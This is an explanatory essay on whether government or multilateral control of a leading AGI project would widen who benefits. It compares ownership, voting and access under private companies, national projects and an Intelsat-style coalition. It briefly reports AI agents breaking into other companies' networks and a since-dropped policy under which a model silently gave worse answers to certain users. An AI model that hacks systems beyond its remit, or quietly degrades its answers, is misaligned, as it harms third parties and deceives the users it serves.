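# Whether Public or Multilateral Control of a Leading AI Project Widens Who Benefits

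## Control, ownership and access in an AI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. Several private companies are trying to build it. Whoever directs the leading project, meaning the one that has or is about to have the most capable systems, will have a large say in what those systems do and for whom. Some writers would therefore prefer that a national government, a coalition of governments or a worldwide body direct it rather than a company.

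Part of the case for public control is that a government answers to its citizens, who far outnumber the owners a company answers to. If a company were a few months from AGI and a legislator proposed that the state take it over so that it would serve more people, would the takeover have that effect?

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first AGI project might grow into a de facto world government, it becomes more desirable for governments to lead it, and for several to do so together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, is doubtful about government control. He argues that an American government project would shut almost everyone out of ownership, since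 the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, whereas people in many countries can buy shares in a company. Under his alternative, open global investment (OGI), companies would build AGI, investors everywhere could buy shares, and the host government would regulate.

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Some of it comes from the word "benefit", which covers several different things.

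### Four senses of "benefit"

A person or country can gain from an AI project in at least four ways, and can gain in any one of these ways without the other three.

- A say in what the system does. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose single share can elect and remove a majority of the board. That share carries no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They have votes and no profits.
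- A share of the returns. In October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which could give to non-profits or pay money directly to particular populations, as reported in The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). People who received such a payment would gain from the company's growth and have no vote in it.
- Access. A Claude subscriber owns nothing and votes on nothing. Access also comes in grades. When Anthropic reopened two models around the start of July 2026, after a government order had interrupted access to them, the general public got Claude Fable 5, while the stronger Mythos 5 went only to American organisations with federal approval (Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) has the details).
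- Protection from the system's being used against you. Forethought recommends that a coalition building AGI give outside countries credible reassurance that it won't violate their sovereignty later. The note pairs this with material benefits, but a country could in principle get the reassurance alone.

A firm can also have the first three of the four without the last. It could own Anthropic shares, vote them and use Claude every day, and still have AI agents break into its network. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems.

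A change of control can give one kind of benefit to more people and another kind to fewer. The Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX took part in a recent $65 billion funding round for Anthropic. If the American government nationalised Anthropic, American voters would gain an indirect say in how it is run, but MGX would presumably lose its claim on future profits.

A principal is a person or body whose instructions or interests the project must serve. A beneficiary is anyone who gains from the project, with or without a say in it. The definition of a principal includes interests because some people have a formal claim on a project but no power to direct it. For example, people materially affected by Anthropic's conduct can't instruct the company, but they are formally principals because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This legal form obliges its board to weigh their interests alongside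 those of stockholders and the company's stated public purpose.

### What there is to control

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good enough. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model without asking its maker, and can also retrain it to behave differently. Holding the weights is therefore a much stronger position than having a subscription, which the company can cancel. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. If so, it would have fuller access to frontier models than the American government has, despite having no vote or shares in those companies.

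Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. It is expensive, whereas copying a weights file costs almost nothing. It is also physically located in some country, whose government can tax it, cut off its power or seize it. Someone with the weights but little compute can run only a few copies of the model, or run them slowly.

A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a document that sets out how a model should behave, whom it should obey, and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Engineers train the model to follow it. A specification can require a model to refuse certain requests even from its own developer, so it can protect people who have no vote in the project, unless someone rewrites it to remove that rule.

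Control of these three things might matter much more than control of an ordinary company because an intelligence explosion is possible. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the research, so progress becomes very fast. Nobody knows how far this loop would run. Forethought argues that the outcome depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts, and how much of it one project can achieve without outside suppliers. At the extreme, the first project could gain so large a lead that it alone decides what happens next, including whether to share power again. If progress hits bottlenecks, competitors catch up and governments have time to respond, so it matters less who was first.

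### From citizen to model

Even if a democratic government owns the project, the group that the system serves can get smaller at each step between the election and the trained model. Citizens elect a legislature, which passes laws and budgets. An executive carries out the laws and appoints a project head, who approves a model specification. Engineers then train a model to follow the specification.

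1. Citizen to legislature. Foreigners drop out here, and so do children. Voters' wishes also arrive blurred, because an election settles many issues at once. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even at the cost of slower development, but he ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth driver of the voter backlash in the November 2026 congressional elections.
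2. Legislature to executive. Those elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. A president can also act where the legislature has not. By the Cato Institute's count, the federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Donald Trump's second term, and a Cato analyst points out in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that it did so without congressional approval.
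3. Executive to project head. Overseers often hold only indirect powers over the person in charge. Anthropic's trust shows the problem in a private setting: it can replace directors, but its disclosed powers don't include dismissing the chief executive. A ministry that appoints a board, which then hires a director, would be in much the same position.
4. Project head to model specification. No document covers every case, and somebody has to settle the unclear ones and approve amendments. Forethought expects that, by default, the project's governing board would have the last word on both. The citizens' representatives might have endorsed the original text and have no part in the revision.
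5. Model specification to model. Training may not produce what the specification describes. The agents that broke into other companies' systems are a small example of behaviour that went beyond what their developers intended. If this link fails badly, the system may not serve any of the people further up the chain.

A project controlled by a few people can still benefit many. A project head who answers to one president could approve a specification that protects foreigners, and a treasury could send money abroad. But people with little control over the model would then depend on the goodwill of those with more.

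Private companies also have a chain of control, which runs from shareholders to the board, the chief executive, the specification and then the model. It starts from a different population, which can include foreigners but leaves out people with nothing to invest. Forethought expects a privately built AGI to be loyal by default either to the chief executive or to the company's governance arrangements, and notes that the largest shareholders probably represent a small fraction of society. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per head under OGI, but asks how much they would have under the realistic alternatives. In both public and private projects, people with formal votes might be unable to keep control once a system became very powerful.

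### Who controls frontier AI at the end of 2026

Private companies control the leading AI projects. In the United States, the main developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Chinese models are consistently months behind American ones on general benchmarks.

Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, but the shares bring little control. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to the company filing cited in Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*. Only one of its five classes of stock was for sale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares this structure with those of earlier technology companies and the New York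 Times. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the publicly sold shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a single special share, which the seven co-founders vote through a joint company, carries the other 50.1%.

In 2025 Bostrom knew of no government or international body that was openly running a frontier AI project, and no clear counterexample seems to have appeared since, though a secret project would not show up. The nearest case is South Korea, which plans to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of state equity into a frontier AI project, possibly through a new company that the country's top developers would join. According to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 Nvidia processors and 800 billion to training data, and the participating companies would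 have to match the state's money. The government chose equity over grants so that the public could eventually share in the returns. But the stated aim is to compete with leading Chinese open-source models, which falls short of leading the world, and work starts only in March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Cawley's *Nvidia is building the world's first 'national AI'* (2026) presents Japan's FRONTia project as a national AI, but, as the title indicates, a private chipmaker is building it.

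Governments have a good deal of leverage without owning anything. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) uses a wider definition of nationalisation that includes procurement, subsidies, export controls, compute allocation, national-security vetoes and equity stakes, and argues that by this definition it has already begun. Export controls on advanced chips affect which countries can get compute. Large government contracts give a developer a reason to keep officials happy. In June 2026, OpenAI temporarily limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request. The same month, Trump signed an order for federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, though developers take part voluntarily.

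The federal government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but none of the government stakes that CBS News names is in a developer of frontier models. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company.

The most prominent government initiative of the year left control where it was. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended and did not sign, and neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon or Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. Business Standard's *US AI accord* goes through the four layers of controls:

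- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into technical systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

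The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards, which might later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reads its terms as inviting the companies to police themselves. Of the four senses of benefit, the accord concerns protection. Its four layers don't give anyone outside the companies a vote, a payment or access.

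By early December some of the companies were asking for more government oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory audits and suggested that the government have authority to block training runs or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that such rules would suit giants and hurt startups that can't afford them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports both positions and finds no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight.

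### The arrangements under comparison

The proposals differ in who owns the project, who votes on its decisions and who gets the money. In some, members' votes are weighted, usually by investment or use.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who votes | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company (Anthropic, late 2026) | Shareholders | Co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most of the board | Shareholders; governments through tax; a pledged public benefit fund |
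| Public stake in a private company | Mostly private shareholders, with a minority holding for a government or public fund | Private shareholders; Kalash would cap or suspend the state's votes | Shareholders, including the public fund |
| Open global investment (OGI) | Investors worldwide, including governments and pension funds | Shareholders, with different votes for different share classes; the host government regulates | Shareholders; governments through tax |
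| National project | One government, or a company under its direction | Officials of that government, whom citizens reach through elections | That country's treasury, and any private owners who remain |
| Coalition project | A limited group of governments | Member governments; Forethought favours fixed, weighted votes | Members, plus outsiders to whom members promise a share |
| Worldwide project | All participating states | All participating states, under whatever rule the charter sets | Potentially every state, under a formula that states would have to negotiate |

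The Gini coefficient is a common way to compare the ownership and payment columns. It measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person holds everything. It equals the average gap between the holdings of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. If a fraction *p* of the population shares everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*, so a project that one tenth of humanity owned in equal parts would score 0.9.

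Bostrom applies the measure to influence as well as money, and by his estimates OGI is less unequal than an American national project. This assumes that people hold influence in proportion to their shares or votes. Assuming proportionality is reasonable for money but less reasonable for votes, since someone with 49.9% of the votes can lose every time to someone with 50.1%.

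## A single project run by one government

Anthropic's co-founders can outvote all of the company's public shareholders combined. Supporters of a national project expect whoever builds AGI first to hold a lot of political power, and they think it is unacceptable to hold such power under this arrangement, even if it may be acceptable for running a software business.

### Why a government rather than a company

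The philosopher Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's note on world government, makes the case from four premises:

- Nobody designed corporate governance to control political power, and nobody has tested it at that job.
- Even if a private AGI answered to the company's formal governance and not to the chief executive alone, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or just start ignoring them once the AGI existed.
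- Democratic government is the best approach to political power that anyone has tried, and governments have far more legitimacy than companies in using it.
- The host government would probably intervene in a private project anyway. It would then be running something that it had set up in a hurry and without other countries.

The point about legitimacy is clearest for people on the losing side. An American who voted against the president can vote again at the next election, whether or not she owns anything. At Anthropic, people without shares get no vote, and people with only a few shares have too few votes to change the result.

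MacAskill doesn't claim these points settle the matter, and he is hesitant about public control in general. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he tentatively prefers a project shared by several democracies, but worries that it would be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private development. The same worries seem to apply to a single government's project.

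In *IV. The Project*, from his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that no chief executive or non-profit board should command superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, any more than they should command a nuclear arsenal. He writes that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept governments in check for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had him back within days.

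In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett proposed nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna's *Who should own AI?* (2026) sets out their reasons before rejecting most of the proposal. They think AI, like nuclear technology, has both civilian and military uses and so deserves similar state control. They expect the economic power of a few firms to turn into political power unless the public owns those firms. They also think the public has earned a share of the returns because it funded decades of the underlying research and generated the training data. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also argues that the public should own AI because the public built it.

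*唯有AI國有化 才能承擔最後責任？*, an opinion piece from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has suggested another reason the leading labs may end up publicly owned: their legal liabilities could outgrow what a company can pay. Otherwise, the public would bear the firms' losses while their profits stayed private.

The argument from training data is awkward for a national project because people all over the world wrote the text that the models learned from. If writing it earns a share of the returns, Nigerians and Brazilians have earned one too, but the American treasury has no duty to pay them. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) rejects the premise, arguing that influencing an invention doesn't make anyone its owner.

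### Taking a company over and directing it

"Nationalisation" can mean that the state takes the company, or that the company stays private and the state tells it what to do.

Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over the leading AI project. After some readers took his October 2026 column for a bailout proposal, Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question". Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a takeover only if the two companies fail in the financial markets. Congress would then oversee their research and product work as it oversees national laboratories. Local or regional bodies would own the data centres and run them like water or electricity utilities, with regulated charges. Anthropic's large November flotation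 suggests that at least one of the two companies is some way from failing in the markets.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to come closer to directing the project. He thought the labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and that a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government would have a relationship with the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Officials would be in charge during the dangerous period, and private firms would develop civilian uses afterwards.

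Direction also needs less new law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put national-security orders ahead of a company's other customers. Ackerman's *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars, November 2025) describes what the act allows. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and the next year Congress declined to renew the president's power under the act to requisition property. A president can still set priorities for any resource he declares scarce, critical or essential. Ackerman proposes using this power to impose contracts at rates just short of confiscation, and putting failing companies into receivership. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic in early 2026.

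The most readily available form of state control is a problem for the legitimacy argument. It lets the president direct the company on the president's own finding, with little involvement from Congress. Voters could influence it only indirectly, through a presidential election every four years.

Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. The idea once had official support from a congressional commission on China, which formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). He also expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems on its own, to help convince Washington. AI agents did break into other companies' networks in 2026, but the White House ended up with a voluntary accord. The labs haven't merged, but his dates haven't passed yet. Altman has said that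 AGI might be better as a government project, but Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes him adding that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies.

### Accountable to which people, and through whom

Bostrom answers the democratic argument by supposing that American democracy works perfectly and every citizen has an equal say in the project. Even then, 95.8% of the world's people would have no ownership or influence. The excluded countries account for 74% of the world economy, or 85% after adjusting for purchasing power.

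This argument is a good reply to the claim that a national project would serve humanity. It doesn't show that a company would share voting power more widely, since seven co-founders are a much smaller group than the American electorate. It is stronger on money, because a government takeover could cost foreign shareholders their entire stake. It concerns only ownership and influence, and a national project that gave foreigners no say could still sell its services abroad or promise not to use the system against other countries.

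In his note, MacAskill argues that a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a de facto world government, because its host government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it and can forcibly take it over. A government project has no such body above it, so only other countries could restrain it, by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain. A company may therefore be both worse at holding political power and less likely to end up with it. Nationalising the company gives voters a claim on it but also removes the outside body that could have stopped it.

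The claim may also be weak in practice. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and he worries that AGI could make coups easier by automating policing and military work. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat that secrecy, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Adam Thierer objects on different grounds in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes and profit-sharing deals). He argues that people learn which ideas work when firms in a market are free to try them and fail, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable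 regulation. If he is right, public control would give more people a claim on AI but make the technology less useful to them.

Khanna partly agrees. He thinks state-run labs might produce safer AI, but that it would very likely be slower and less capable. He finds the case for state control strongest for frontier models and weakest for the thousands of firms building applications on top of them. Aschenbrenner also shares Thierer's general preference for private enterprise, but makes an exception for superintelligence because he regards it as a weapon. He and Thierer disagree mostly about what superintelligence is.

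### One Western project or several

The ownership of the leading project and the number of projects can vary separately. Bostrom's OGI model allows for a single private firm, while Schneier and Sanders would have public labs work alongside private ones. Aschenbrenner's merged effort is a single public project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider only the number of projects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

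A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation might have slowed separate companies anyway. Rivals also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

The effect on racing with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country that is well ahead can afford to slow down just before superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. Pooling all Western compute would speed up development and lengthen the lead, so going faster early could make it easier to pause later. But there are several ways for this to fail:

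- China might centralise in response, and might be better at it.
- China might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- The merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced.
- A government that had set the project up in order to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

Hadshar and Davidson don't think it's clear how these net out.

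A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best security. It would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come earlier, and a very large project would have many people and buildings to guard. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single project's weights would be more difficult to steal, but that thieves would put more effort into stealing them. Centralising would therefore probably do more to keep weights from small groups than from China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. Aschenbrenner is much more pessimistic about private companies' security, and thinks security alone nearly justifies a government project.

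They are more confident that centralising would concentrate power, though they are unsure how much. The single project would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also sit closer to the White House, since a president could be closely involved with one project but not with five. People outside the project would have worse access to advanced AI, because no competitor would be pushing it to sell to them.

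Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be net bad. They expect racing with China to intensify and think several projects could be secure enough, so they see few benefits to offset the extra concentration of power. They say they could be wrong, for example if good security is possible only in a single project or if China lacks the compute to respond. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%, and someone with a higher estimate might reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for more caution.

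One of Hadshar and Davidson's arguments against a single project looks weaker than it did in 2024. They thought it pretty feasible to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies, but two years later the main federal initiative was a voluntary accord. This doesn't straightforwardly favour a national project, because the government that failed to regulate several companies would also run the single project. Hadshar and Davidson similarly argue that good versions of either arrangement depend on the American government doing its job well.

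Hadshar and Davidson argue that two projects could both survive if the market is large enough, in reply to some people who think the comparison is moot because training will become too expensive for more than one. If AGI brings in revenue *R* and each project spends *C* on training, two projects that split the revenue equally both cover their costs as long as *R* is more than double *C*. This assumes that total revenue stays the same when the second firm arrives. If the two firms cut prices to win customers, *R* falls, and the market has to start out larger than the formula suggests.

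### How competition spreads the gains

Those price cuts are how competition benefits people who have no shares and no vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of AI legal work is worth $100 to a small business and costs $5 to supply. A sole supplier could charge $90 and leave the customer $10 better off. If three firms offer much the same service, each can undercut the others to win customers, and the price moves towards $5. The customer then keeps almost $95 of the value. Customers can benefit in this way in any country where the firms are allowed to sell. They also have a choice of model specifications, so they can try another company's model if one refuses a legitimate request.

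Bostrom sees an advantage in having several AGI companies, since rivals may compete away a substantial part of the profit that a monopoly would keep. Low prices and a large public dividend are therefore hard to combine, because money that customers keep does not reach a treasury. Schneier and Sanders say that the best models perform much alike and that open-source and Chinese competitors, a few months behind, give similar ones away, so they doubt that the labs will ever make sustainable profits. This price pressure benefits users, at least until companies can no longer pay for the next model.

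Having a few competitors doesn't guarantee wide access. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of private labs already decide who may work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski proposes an open research commons, well funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could do frontier work without joining one of the labs.

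Competition could do serious harm if safety turns out to need one coordinated developer. Cheap access to AI would have been worth very little if a misaligned system later caused a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner imagines a lab that is considering delaying its next training run by three months because its safety measurements have become ambiguous. If its rivals keep going, the lab may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Bostrom notes that, similarly, when one company holds back a harmful product, another may sell it. A single developer could give up some of its lead to be more careful. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could move fast enough to get the same result from separate companies, but he also admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

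### A project that only pre-trains

Hadshar and Davidson outline a compromise with one frontier developer and several competing sellers. The central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It would have to give several private companies access to models close to its best. These companies would fine-tune the models, a shorter stage of training that adapts them to particular jobs, and compete to sell the results. The law could also restrict the project's right to earn money, lobby politicians or invest in the media.

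A single government project that sold access to its model through competing companies would put the most dangerous work in one place, where one decision could pause it, while still giving customers a choice of sellers. How much customers gained would depend on the wholesale price the project charged. Sellers could compete on their own margins and still pass on a high wholesale price, because none of them could buy the underlying model elsewhere.

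Hadshar and Davidson doubt that anyone could hold the project to its limited role. If it stopped sharing its models, it would be breaking a policy, but it wouldn't lose customers to a rival as a company would. They haven't seen a plan that comes close to explaining what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. The project would also be allowed to keep its best model for itself, so its advantage over the companies and officials meant to restrain it could grow with each generation.

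They also describe the reverse arrangement, in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The leader might have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, which would limit its lead. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier instead proposes adding government-funded models to the market as a public option, so that private companies would have to match their price, quality and ethical standards. This would protect customers without creating a monopoly, but the private labs would still race each other.

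## A project shared by a coalition of governments

A coalition project would give some other countries shares and votes, whereas they could restrain a national project only from outside. Their power within the coalition would depend on the voting rules, because the United States would almost certainly contribute more money and technology than any other member.

Governments have jointly built a commercially important technology before. Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964, owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They think Intelsat should be considered as a model for an AGI project alongside the more familiar Manhattan Project and CERN, the physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for war or pure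 science.

### How Intelsat worked

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. The American government came to want a different system, because it was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it hoped to win influence in poorer countries by connecting them. In August 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other nations. Telephone companies and other carriers owned half its shares, the general public owned the rest, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

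European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc for the best deal they could get. The United States brought in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. It kept the talks away from the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delays and expected poorer countries to want one vote per country. Fifteen countries signed interim agreements on 20 August 1964, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969.

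Each member had a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including the domestic calls raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system, while other companies competed for the contracts to develop it.

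Intelsat's governing committee had to try for unanimity first, and it usually succeeded. If it failed, it voted under the rules in UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966):

- Ordinary matters needed a majority of the votes cast, which COMSAT could supply alone.
- Fourteen kinds of important decision needed COMSAT's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. They included the type of satellite, the main budgets, the charges to users and any large contract.
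- If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for certain decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches.

Canada (3.75 points), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) together had exactly the 8.5 points that the lower threshold required. With their support, the United States could pass these decisions after 60 days even if Europe was united against them. Before then it needed another four points, which Britain, France or West Germany could each have supplied. No group could pass an important decision without the United States.

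### Checking the American share

Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1% and the lowest it could fall at 50.5%. These two figures don't fit together. The treaty let new members take up to 17% of the votes between them, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion. A member's lowest possible share was therefore its original quota multiplied by 0.83:

- 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9
- 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6

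The treaty's annex gives the American quota as 61.0%, which brings the result close to the reported floor. The annex's nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100% with this figure but only 99.1% with 60.1%, which is probably 61.0% with its last two digits swapped.

The slip matters because with 50.6% the United States could win any ordinary vote on its own, however many countries joined, whereas if it held 49.9%, the other members could have outvoted it if they all voted together.

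Newcomers also changed which allies the United States needed. If they had filled their whole 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would together have fallen to about 7.1 points, too few to meet even the lower threshold. The newcomers' votes would have met the higher one, so the United States could have passed important decisions without any other original member if enough newcomers agreed.

The interim terms favoured the United States, which in return promised to renegotiate them. Under the treaty, the permanent arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and give all parties a chance to influence general policy. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

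The United States gave up its majority even though the interim agreement would have stayed in force until something replaced it. This is an encouraging sign that a leading power may be willing to share control later. But all sides had expected American technological dominance to decline, and the Americans mostly cared about the early choices, especially the type of satellite. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a country whose lead in AGI was growing might be less willing to give up control.

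Intelsat later lost business to national and regional satellite systems and then to fibre-optic cables. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American motive for supporting it. In 2001 it became a private company.

### Who gained from the satellites

Allies got a return on their investment, a vote, the right to run their own ground stations and free use of the project's inventions. They could also win contracts in rough proportion to their quotas, but only when their bids matched the competition on quality, price and timing. They couldn't have built a comparable system themselves at the time, so this arrangement was better for them than an American system in which they had no share.

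Poorer countries gained mainly through the choice of satellite. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so its system would have needed more satellites and much more expensive ground stations. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve other regions. Intelsat used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) lists Cameroon, Ceylon, Ethiopia, Ghana, India and Indonesia among the parties. AT&T never built its system, so we can't be certain whom it would have left out, but many of these countries would probably have waited longer for service because of its costs.

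Poorer countries made this gain because the dominant member wanted influence over them, and because Intelsat charged everyone the same rate. When competition pushed prices down in rich countries, Intelsat had to lower them in poor countries too, where they would otherwise have been much higher. MacAskill and Hadshar give this as one reason rich countries stopped supporting the organisation. Votes had little to do with the gain, since all the newcomers together could never hold more than 17% of them.

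Research on other international bodies suggests that such luck is unusual. Druschke and Nievas (2026) built a historical database of more than 60 of them and examined those that set a fixed price for votes. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to the size of their economies, and high-income countries hold 70% of the votes. World Inequality Database (2026), which summarises this work, adds that institutions with concentrated votes send a disproportionate share of their resources to geopolitically aligned countries. Intelsat is only a partial exception, because the United States was trying to win over non-aligned countries.

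### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) adapts the model into a detailed proposal with a draft treaty. He calls it a work in progress and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. He wants a good version ready in case a shock suddenly makes governments interested.

The proposed coalition would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Other governments, companies and individuals could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, though Taiwan could also join later.

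| Who holds the shares | Share of equity | Do the shares carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission | 10%, half of it in equal parts per country and half by population | Unclear |
| Later members, who buy in stages | 23% | Yes for governments, no for companies and individuals |

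Founding governments would pay in proportion to their shares. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage, and own the resulting models. Half its data centres would be in the United States, but encrypted weights and shutdown switches would make it harder for the United States to take over the project.

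Members would also stop training frontier models on their own. Under the draft treaty, a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations (individual calculations) would need the project's approval, and inspectors would check that the resulting model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The project would be a monopoly by design, because MacAskill wants the developer to be far enough ahead to slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. As with a single national project, customers could lose price competition.

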